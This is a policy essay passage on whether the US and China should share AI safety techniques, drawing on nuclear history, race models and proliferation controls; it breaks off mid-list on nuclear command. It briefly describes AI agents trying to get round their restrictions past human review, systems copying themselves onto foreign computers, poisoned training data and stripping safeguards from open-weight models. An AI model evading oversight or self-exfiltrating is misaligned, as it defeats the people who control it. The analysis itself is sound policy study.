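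Hecker's account contains a stronger argument against the exchange than the one about stolen designs. He believes Chinese visitors cared more about how Americans organised their research than about the details of American weapons. Knowing how to run a first-class laboratory remains useful after those details are out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons programme largely on the American model, with large computer simulations and a graduate school inside the weapons complex. The exchange itself probably contributed little to this, because most of it happened after the exchange ended and China could learn a lot from published work and from students returning from abroad. But people who work together pick up this kind of knowledge in the same way they pick up the tacit knowledge that makes complex safety devices work, so a government can't easily allow one and prevent the other.

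Hecker still thinks that cooperating was right. It gave the Americans an unprecedented view of China's weapons programme, which they then lost.

### How far four cases can go

The Soviet case is the best evidence for Ding, because a purely political explanation would predict that the United States would refuse to share during the most dangerous years of the Cold War. The other three cases fit both explanations. Russia had the most contact with American engineers, but it was also friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and Washington worried more about its weakness than its strength. A case that would help separate the two explanations would involve a complex device and two countries with close technical ties but bad relations, or weak technical ties but good relations. None of the four cases does.

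Most joint American–Russian work on nuclear security ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, despite two decades of contact between the scientists. Trust among engineers may be necessary for sharing complex technology, but it did not keep this work going when relations collapsed.

The cases also show whether the United States shared its technology, but we can't tell from them whether sharing prevented accidents or how much withholding it reduced safety. None of the four countries has had an unauthorised nuclear explosion, including the two from which Washington withheld help. China made some improvements by itself. In 1996 it claimed to have tested a device with explosives that are much less likely to go off by accident.

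### A permissive action link for AI

Some people have called for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that Ding's findings bear on whether this is feasible. Feasibility depends on what the AI lock would control.

The closest AI equivalent to the simple lock is a rule about who can authorise an action. For example, a developer might require two people to enter separate codes before anyone can copy a frontier model's parameters, or an army might require a code from a senior officer before an AI system can fire a weapon. One government can explain such a rule to another in a few sentences. The recipient builds its own version, so it needn't fear a backdoor, and the rule doesn't help it make its AI more capable. These rules are worth sharing, but they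 mainly restrain people. Unlike a warhead, a capable AI system acting outside human direction might look for a way round them.

A lock in AI chips that would block very large training runs without permission is much more like the complex devices. China would have the same reason to distrust an American chip with a lock in it as Pakistan had to distrust an American lock on a warhead. The two countries could design the lock together, but their engineers would then need to discuss how their chips work and how an attacker might defeat the lock.

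Methods for making a model itself behave safely don't fit either type neatly. Developers can share a training recipe as code and data, which contain much of what an engineer would once have had to teach in person. The recipient can read the code but may struggle to tell whether someone has planted harmful examples in the data. Some of these methods also make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. When a recipe fails on the recipient's own frontier model, the recipient may need advice from people who have seen how that model was trained, which would make the technique as hard to share as an advanced lock.

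Ding's theory implies that this last kind of help requires the engineers to know each other before an emergency. Elmgren recommends that American and Chinese AI specialists start meeting now, if only to discuss how to govern AI models, so that they have some relationship to draw on later. Such meetings would reveal few technical secrets. But if they grow into regular work inside each other's laboratories, Chinese visitors may learn how American companies organise their research, which could be worth more to them than any single safety technique.

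## Whether a leading power should share alignment advances with a trailing rival

Suppose an American company discovers a training method that makes frontier models much less likely to deceive the people supervising them, and Chinese developers don't have it. Sharing the method might prevent a disaster, but it would probably also help China compete in AI.

The case for sharing such a technique has four premises:

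1. A misaligned system built by the rival would endanger the leader too.
2. The rival would adopt the technique.
3. The technique would reduce the danger by more than it added to the rival's strength.
4. Withholding the technique wouldn't keep it secret for long anyway.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, and if it wins there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Sharing the technique cuts the risk of catastrophe if the rival wins to 20 per cent, but raises the rival's chance of winning to 30 per cent.

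| Outcome | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The leader wins safely | 72% | 63% |
| The rival wins safely | 12% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | 16% | 13% |

In 100 such races, sharing prevents three catastrophes but costs the leader nine safe victories. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a safe rival victory would be. Let the leader's own safe victory be worth 1, catastrophe 0, and a safe rival victory $v$. Sharing pays only if

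$$0.63+0.24v>0.72+0.12v, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v>0.75.$$

A value of 0.75 means that the leader would be as content with a guaranteed safe victory for its rival as with a gamble that gave it a 75 per cent chance of its own safe victory and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. An official who would accept more than a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to stop China winning should not share the technique. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won suggests a value close to zero. Other people would put it much higher, and there is little evidence to settle the question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that it is very hard to predict how such advanced AI would affect international relations.

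### Whether the rival's failures would reach the leader

Some accidents mostly hurt the side that causes them. When the American armed forces moved quickly to new kinds of aircraft during the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people but did not harm Germany. Similarly, if a Chinese model wrecked the factories it was running, the damage would fall mostly on China. China would have a strong reason to want a technique that prevented this, but the United States would have little reason to supply it. The United States would have a much stronger reason to share a technique that kept a system from copying itself onto computers abroad or mistaking an exercise for an attack.

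The example also leaves out a reason to share. In it, only the winner's system is dangerous, but a losing rival may still finish its own system and lose control of it. Sharing an alignment technique would reduce that danger even when the leader wins.

### Whether the rival would use the technique

Suppose the rival uses the shared work to make its models more capable but applies the safety part carelessly, so that its chance of catastrophe falls only to 30 per cent. Total risk is then 16 per cent, the same as without sharing, and the leader has lost part of its lead.

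Chinese developers have been quick to adopt foreign methods that make models better. Alibaba trained its Qwen2 models, released in 2024, partly with direct preference optimisation, a simple way of training on human preferences that Stanford researchers had published the year before. This method makes a model more helpful as well as better behaved. A leader can most safely share techniques that only make a model safer, but a company in a hurry has much less reason to adopt those, especially if they make the model slower or more expensive to run.

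The rival may also suspect a trick, such as harmful examples planted in the training data. A shared technique is most likely to be useful if it is cheap and comes with a test the rival can run on its own models to see whether the technique works.

### Whether the technique reduces danger more than it adds strength

The result of the example depends heavily on how much sharing strengthens the rival. If sharing raises the rival's chance of winning to only 22 per cent, instead of 30, the leader should share if it values a safe rival victory at more than about 0.32. If sharing doesn't change the rival's chance of winning, the leader should share as long as it prefers a safe rival victory to catastrophe. It therefore matters a great deal whether safety work can be shared without also improving the rival's capabilities.

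However, the example assumes that neither side changes its behaviour in response to the technique. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop that assumption. They model two states racing to use a powerful technology before they fully understand it:

1. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period it has some chance of moving up a level, so a laggard can catch up.
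2. Each state either waits or uses a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race.
3. Using the most powerful version it can build carries a probability $\delta_0$ of a disaster that harms both states. A version one level below its knowledge carries a smaller probability, $\delta_1$.
4. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

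Each state values winning at 0, a disaster at −1 and losing at $-e$, where $e$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states. Each must therefore choose between using a risky version now and waiting for a safer one, knowing that its rival may not wait.

In one example, $e$ is 0.3, $\delta_1$ is 5 per cent, and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states can hold back, and they use the safer version if the trailing state catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

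A safety technique can therefore do harm by moving the states from the cautious situation to the reckless one. With the other settings in this example, the overall chance of disaster works out at about 4 per cent when $\delta_0$ is 25 per cent. When a new technique cuts $\delta_0$ to 15 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 16 per cent. Even cutting it to 5 per cent would leave the overall chance slightly above 5 per cent, a little worse than before anyone improved anything. (These figures assume that the two states manage to settle on the safest behaviour that is stable, so they describe the best case.)

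Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk when enmity is higher. Hostile states are already willing to use their most dangerous technology, so a safety improvement reduces their caution less. But the leader has less reason to share with a hostile rival. In the worked example, enmity $e$ equals $1-v$, so sharing benefits the leader only if $e$ is below 0.25. The leader is therefore most willing to share when relations are fairly good, which is also when a small safety improvement is most likely to increase risk. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the tension seems real. If Washington and Beijing each think that losing would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, a shared technique would probably make the world safer, but neither government would want to share it.

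Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they would reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology, so that states have a reason to choose it over the riskier one. The advice to wait is hard to follow in AI because alignment research mostly advances in small steps. By the time several steps add up to a large improvement, the rival may be building a different kind of system.

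### Risk compensation inside an AI company

Risk compensation can happen without a deliberate decision to race faster. Suppose a Chinese company uses AI agents to write software, and in one job in 1,000 an agent tries to get round its restrictions. Engineers review the work and catch 90 per cent of these attempts. In a million jobs, agents make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed.

An American technique now cuts the rate of attempts to one in 5,000, which leaves 200 attempts. If the engineers keep reviewing the work, only 20 succeed. But review is slow and expensive, and the company may decide that the agents have become reliable enough to work without it. Then all 200 succeed. That is twice as many as before the technique, even though the agents make a fifth as many attempts when the company gives them no extra work.

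A company could also respond by giving its agents access to more sensitive systems or by starting the next training run sooner. In the RAND commentary, Elmgren compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". How much faster they would drive depends on whether fear of accidents is holding them back now. If a Chinese company has already dropped human review to keep up with American competitors, the technique cuts its successful attempts from 1,000 to 200. American officials faced the same question about Pakistan's nuclear weapons and couldn't answer it.

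### A rival that catches up

Stafford and colleagues show that a gain in the rival's strength can make the race safer, whereas the worked example treats any such gain as a loss for the leader. A trailing rival that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with its present technology will use that technology before understanding it. If the rival catches up, it can compete just as well with a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. But if the rival is so far behind that it has given up, helping it catch up adds a second competitor and raises the risk.

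An experiment supports the worry about trailing rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants choosing between safe and unsafe development were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A simplified game is only weak evidence of how governments behave, though.

Bessent estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind, so China looks much more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. That is some reason to doubt that holding China back always makes Americans safer, but it isn't a good reason to give China capability research. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results too generally, and they think reducing the enmity may be more effective. They also assume that being ahead in knowledge doesn't itself affect the chance that the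 rival wins in a given period. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and many people in both governments seem to think the AI race is like that.

### Safer now or safer later

Some safety advances make waiting more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

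Compare two firms that start level and exactly at the limit of what is safe. They can both race at full speed, or they can both "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leading firm is past the limit. Both firms do at least as well by pacing if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

Here $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development, $\alpha$ is how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and $\beta$ is how quickly its rival's progress reduces them.

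For example, suppose that $g$ is 0.5 and $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.04, so that pacing is better when $\lambda$ is at least 0.02. At a disaster rate of 0.03, both firms prefer pacing. If a new technique halves the rate to 0.015, they would both rather race. But if the technique also speeds up later safety research, so that $g$ rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.012 and both prefer pacing again. (Preferring it isn't always enough. At intermediate disaster rates, Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing can be stable, so two firms may race although both would be better off pacing.)

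A leader deciding what to share should distinguish fixes for today's models, which reduce the danger of going too fast, from better methods of safety research, which increase the benefit of waiting. But general systems for automating alignment research, which might speed it up the most, are also among the easiest to repurpose for capability research.

### How long secrecy would last

Safety research is hard to keep secret because most of it consists of ideas, code and data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that economists consistently find more spillovers from such intangible assets than from tangible ones. Companies are therefore likely to do too little safety research, since their competitors get some of the benefit without paying for it.

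The chance that a rival will get the technique anyway, through a leak or its own research, makes the leader's decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival would work out the whole technique just as soon by itself. The leader's decision then makes a difference only in the other 40 per cent of cases. This shrinks the expected benefit and the expected harm of sharing by the same proportion, so sharing is still better only if a safe rival victory is worth more than 0.75.

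The answer changes if the rival would discover only part of the technique. Developers search harder for ways to make their models more capable than for ways to make them safer. Suppose China would find the capability gain by itself but not the safety gain. Its chance of winning then rises to 30 per cent whatever the United States does. If the United States withholds the technique, the chance of catastrophe if China wins stays at 40 per cent, and the total risk of catastrophe is 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if it shares. Sharing is clearly better in this case, even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be only slightly better than catastrophe.

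Elmgren wrote in January 2025 that the United States quite clearly led China in technical safety research. This makes partial rediscovery more plausible, but we can't predict from an overall lead how soon Chinese researchers would find any particular technique.

### What the laboratories publish now

Much alignment research is already public. In 2022 the American company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. In 2026 Chen and colleagues released code for automating alignment research. American and Chinese researchers also write safety papers together.

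American companies have published less than some Chinese companies about how they build frontier models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Publishing such details helps other developers build capable models, but it doesn't necessarily show them how to make those models safe.

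These examples don't show how much safety research companies in either country keep to themselves. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that even companies that release their findings do so after a delay and keep some of their research private. Still, the American government doesn't start out holding all the techniques and deciding which to hand over. To withhold the kind of work that is now published, it would have to tell companies and universities to stop publishing, which would also make it harder for American researchers to learn from each other.

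### Publishing, transferring or withholding

For techniques that add little capability, open publication has several advantages over private sharing. Outside researchers can check the method for mistakes and hidden flaws, so the rival doesn't have to take the leader's word for it. The two governments don't need to negotiate, and no politician has to defend a special favour to China. Other countries' developers can use the technique too. But the leader can't withdraw a technique after publishing it, and gets nothing in return.

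Publishing everything, by contrast, would slow development in Gan's model, in which three companies compete for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If each company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research because that research would advance everyone's models. They would move at the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months instead of 18 to complete a stage of development. (Both figures come from a scenario with many assumed inputs.) This result depends on publishing capability research, the kind rival governments are least willing to share. If companies published only their alignment work, they could still compete for a lead in capability.

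Selective transfer means giving a technique privately to the rival's developers or officials. Private transfer suits techniques that need explanation or adjustment, but it requires the trust between engineers that American and Chinese weapons scientists never had time to build. The rival also learns something about the leader's progress. The main advantage is that the leader can ask for something in return.

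In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up its attempt to build a transformative AI and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both go back to racing. The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

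Paying the laggard to stay out of the race wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

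Stafford and Trager find that whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one high-stakes example, both accept when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader feels safe enough to refuse. Better monitoring would help, but the deal can survive imperfect monitoring.

China is unlikely to accept this bargain, since it would have to concede the race. The bargain would also go beyond narrow cooperation between the two governments. American officials could instead ask for something smaller in return for a technique, such as reports from Chinese developers on how well it worked on their models and whether they had relaxed other safeguards after adopting it. The reports could be false, but they would give the United States some evidence on adoption and risk compensation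 before it decided whether to share the next technique.

Withholding makes the most sense for methods that add a lot of capability but little safety, and for small improvements that might persuade a cautious rival to use a system it would otherwise avoid. But Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain pacing when they can hide new models for longer, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. A government that keeps a dangerous technique to itself may therefore still want to tell its rival roughly how capable its unreleased models are.

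## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and third states

Two rivals can also cooperate by agreeing to keep a technology from everyone else, which doesn't require sharing it with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons, together pressing most other countries not to build them while each built tens of thousands of warheads, mostly to use against the other.

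The United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other because each had cities to lose. A terrorist group has no cities, so it cannot be deterred this way, and every new nuclear state was another government that might start a war and draw both superpowers in. Keeping nuclear weapons from third parties also demanded less of each superpower than cutting its own arsenal, because it left the balance between them roughly unchanged. But neither could stop the spread alone, since if the United States denied its allies nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would fall behind and the weapons would spread anyway.

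### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. According to *The Nuclear Club*, the treaty closed the list of recognised nuclear powers at the start of 1967, with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China on it. The other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work towards eliminating their own arsenals.

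In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters, including both superpowers, then began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It obliges every state to refuse help to non-state groups seeking these weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such groups.

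Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on weaker states, and others see it as a bargain that most states joined willingly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that it had to be both. Suppose that 20 countries could build a bomb. Forcing all 20 to abstain would be too hard for the superpowers. But if 17 of them would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, they will abstain as long as they expect the superpowers to stop the other three, so the superpowers only have to coerce those three.

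Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in helping selected clients towards the bomb. After France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much more troublesome allies, both superpowers became more willing to enforce nonproliferation. Coe and Vaynman call their cooperation collusion because the two governments agreed to it in private, sometimes disguised it, and disadvantaged other states. They conclude that the nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had not found.

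The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the superpowers changed course mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength and feared a West German bomb. He also points out that they made exceptions. The Soviet Union didn't criticise India's test, because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, quotes Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, on US objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

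A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, notes that the great powers agreed on many of their non-proliferation efforts during periods of intense distrust. Distrust alone therefore needn't prevent the United States and China from cooperating to keep dangerous AI from others. Cases where such cooperation failed suggest that it is more likely to fail when one power wants something else more.

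### A plan for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the nuclear reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which superpowers deter each other by threatening sabotage, but it also proposes that they cooperate to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

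The plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Developers would guard their models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run them. Developers would also add safeguards to the models they offer customers, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on questions and answers, and identity checks for virologists and others who need sensitive help.

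Chip tracking makes it harder for a group to train its own powerful model. It does much less to stop a group that downloads a finished model, because running a model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure model weights against well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. They advise against trying to stop a superpower's spies, because that could take years of extreme effort and American companies would lose many of their Chinese researchers. They also consider public release a greater danger than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. This level of security fits well with competition between the United States and China, since each has to keep out only people whom both fear.

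No safeguard is perfect, so the plan relies on several. Suppose a model's refusals, the filters around it and the screening of DNA orders each stop 90 per cent of attempts to make a dangerous virus. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. (Real safeguards would probably do worse, since someone skilled enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next.) But a group that downloads a model can remove its refusals and run it without filters, leaving only the DNA screening, which one attempt in ten gets past.

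A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it from a specialist company. Before shipping, the company screens the order by comparing it with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. The same checks apply whether the customer got advice from a Chinese model, an American one or a textbook. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can try another abroad, so the United States and China each gain if the other's suppliers screen carefully.

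The table compares this with three other measures that the two countries could take.

| Measure | What a rival could learn from cooperating | Use against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Almost nothing about AI | Works as well as before |
| Securing model weights | Little from general advice, a lot from details of a company's defences | None after release |
| Testing before release | Weapons or hacking skills, if the two sides share the tests themselves | Useful only if a bad result can stop the release |
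| Sharing threat reports | How a company spots misuse | Limited, because nobody monitors users who run the model themselves |

DNA screening is the easiest of these measures to separate from the AI race. Testing is harder, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to do it because much of the weapons knowledge it requires is classified.

The American government has at least adopted the general aim. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI.

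### How large the danger is

Governments are unlikely to sacrifice much to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and third states unless they think it lets small groups do a lot more harm than they could without it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. But answering questions about viruses is a different skill from making a virus in a laboratory.

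Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical skill with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. The trial went as follows:

1. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using chatbots.
2. A random draw gave 77 people both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.
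3. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.
4. They attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.
5. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

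Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a little or not at all, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success on a typical task.

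The participants' records suggest why. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling pieces of DNA. A novice can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, which a terrorist group would have to obtain for itself. The result is fairly reassuring about novices using the chatbots of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about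 trained biologists or today's stronger models.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since outpaced the revised trend.

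OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a well-defended real one. But a hacker can do the whole job on a computer, so better advice leads to a completed attack more easily than it does in biology.

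### Open-weight models

Once an open-weight model can do something dangerous, anyone with enough hardware can use it for that purpose. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete still doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a model five months behind could complete tasks about half as long as the best models could. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

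A company that keeps a dangerous model closed may therefore give defenders only about half a year's head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their systems first. Half a year helps, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the software in power and water systems sometimes goes unrepaired for years or decades.

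The main obstacle to joint action is China's strategy of spreading open models. MacCarthy and Schonander write that nearly all Chinese models are open and that China wants to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see pressure against open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry in the name of safety. The Trump administration has also encouraged American open models, citing their "geostrategic value". Open models also benefit users, who can adapt them to their needs and collaborate more easily, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

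A simple model shows when two such countries could agree to hold back. Let $b$ be what a country gains by openly releasing a dangerous model, and $d$ the harm it expects once criminals and terrorists have one. Suppose the two countries' models are equally capable, so that a single release does all the damage. Each country's result is then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
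| The country holds back | $0$ | $-d$ |
| The country releases | $b-d$ | $b-d$ |

If the rival releases its model, a country does better by releasing its own, because it will suffer the harm anyway. If the rival holds back, the country should also hold back as long as the harm from releasing its model exceeds the benefit ($d>b$). When this is true for both countries, they are in an assurance game, and each mainly needs to convince the other that it will hold back. But if $b>d$ for either country, that country will release its model whatever the other does.

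China may well be in this position with today's models. However, $d$ rises as models learn more about making pathogens, while $b$ needn't rise, since few customers want that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. China could keep most of the benefits of openness under this ban, especially if its developers could leave dangerous biology out of their open models. A similar rule for hacking would be harder to accept, because finding software flaws is part of programming well, and programming skill is one of the main things customers pay for.

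Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The Soviet Union violated that convention on a huge scale, but a ban on releasing models would be much easier to check than a ban on making weapons, because nobody can publish a model in secret. The weakness of such a ban is that the other side could retaliate against a violation but couldn't undo the release.

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave restrictions on open models out of the talks for now. They want the two countries to work together on safeguards that still work after users download and modify a model, which is an unsolved technical problem. Beijing would find this much easier to accept than a ban. But if stronger models come out before anyone solves the problem, terrorists will be able to use those too.

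Even an agreement between Washington and Beijing might not keep dangerous AI from terrorists and third states. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, because buyers can play one supplier off against another. Developers outside the United States and China, such as Mistral in France, also release open-weight models.

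### Countries on the outside

India refused to join the NPT partly because the treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. The five have still not given them up. When the Security Council debated Resolution 1540, Pakistan questioned the Council's right to make laws for the whole world, although it voted for the resolution.

Some countries without nuclear weapons did not see the NPT as an imposition. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty's history, traces the treaty to a resolution that Ireland proposed at the United Nations in 1958, and rejects the view that American and Soviet dominance explains it. A small country may be glad to forgo nuclear weapons if its neighbours do the same.

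The bargain is less attractive with AI. A country can run nuclear power stations without owning a bomb, but the same AI model may help a hospital track an epidemic and help a terrorist start one. A country that can't use open models may also depend on foreign companies whose governments can cut off its access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocked sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the American government ordered it to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but continued to restrict the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. After that, a foreign hospital or bank would have good reason to prefer a model it could keep.

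Access to defensive tools is also unequal. By July, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to strengthen software included 150 organisations in only 15 countries. Other countries may face AI-assisted attacks before they have comparable tools to find their own weaknesses. If Coe and Vaynman's theory carries over to AI, enforcing limits will be practical for the two powers only if most countries accept them willingly. The two powers would probably have to offer something in return, such as reliable access to safeguarded models and help in repairing software.

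Some of these arrangements exclude China. Anthropic's programme included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. By the time of the NPT, both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so neither had to support controls that would deny it those weapons. The United States now wants China's help in keeping advanced AI from terrorists while it withholds some American models and the best American chips from China.

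### Governments that use or shelter attackers

Both governments have renounced biological weapons, so neither should openly object to keeping pathogens from terrorists. Hacking is different because both governments do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that armed forces use AI for cyberattacks and that states prepare to attack each other's data centres. An agreement could still keep AI hacking tools from criminals, but each government would want exceptions for the people who hack on its behalf.

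The people who hack for a government aren't always officials. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking both for China's security services and on their own initiative. If an American AI company reported such a group's activity to Beijing, it might be warning the group's own client that someone was watching. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which would help a government deny knowing about them.

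A government may also protect another country's attackers because it needs that country. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, but China has strategic reasons to prevent its collapse. China might therefore tolerate North Korea using AI in such thefts, much as Moscow tolerated India's nuclear test. After A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to spreading nuclear technology, Pakistan pardoned him and refused to let foreign investigators question him, yet it remained an important American ally.

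The two governments would therefore find it easiest to share threat reports about groups that neither has reason to protect, such as a cult that asks a model how to grow a pathogen or a criminal gang that attacks hospitals in both countries. Even then, each side could leave out how it identified the group and pass on only what the other needs to recognise the attack.

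## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that decision is only one step in nuclear command and control, and AI could enter at every step:

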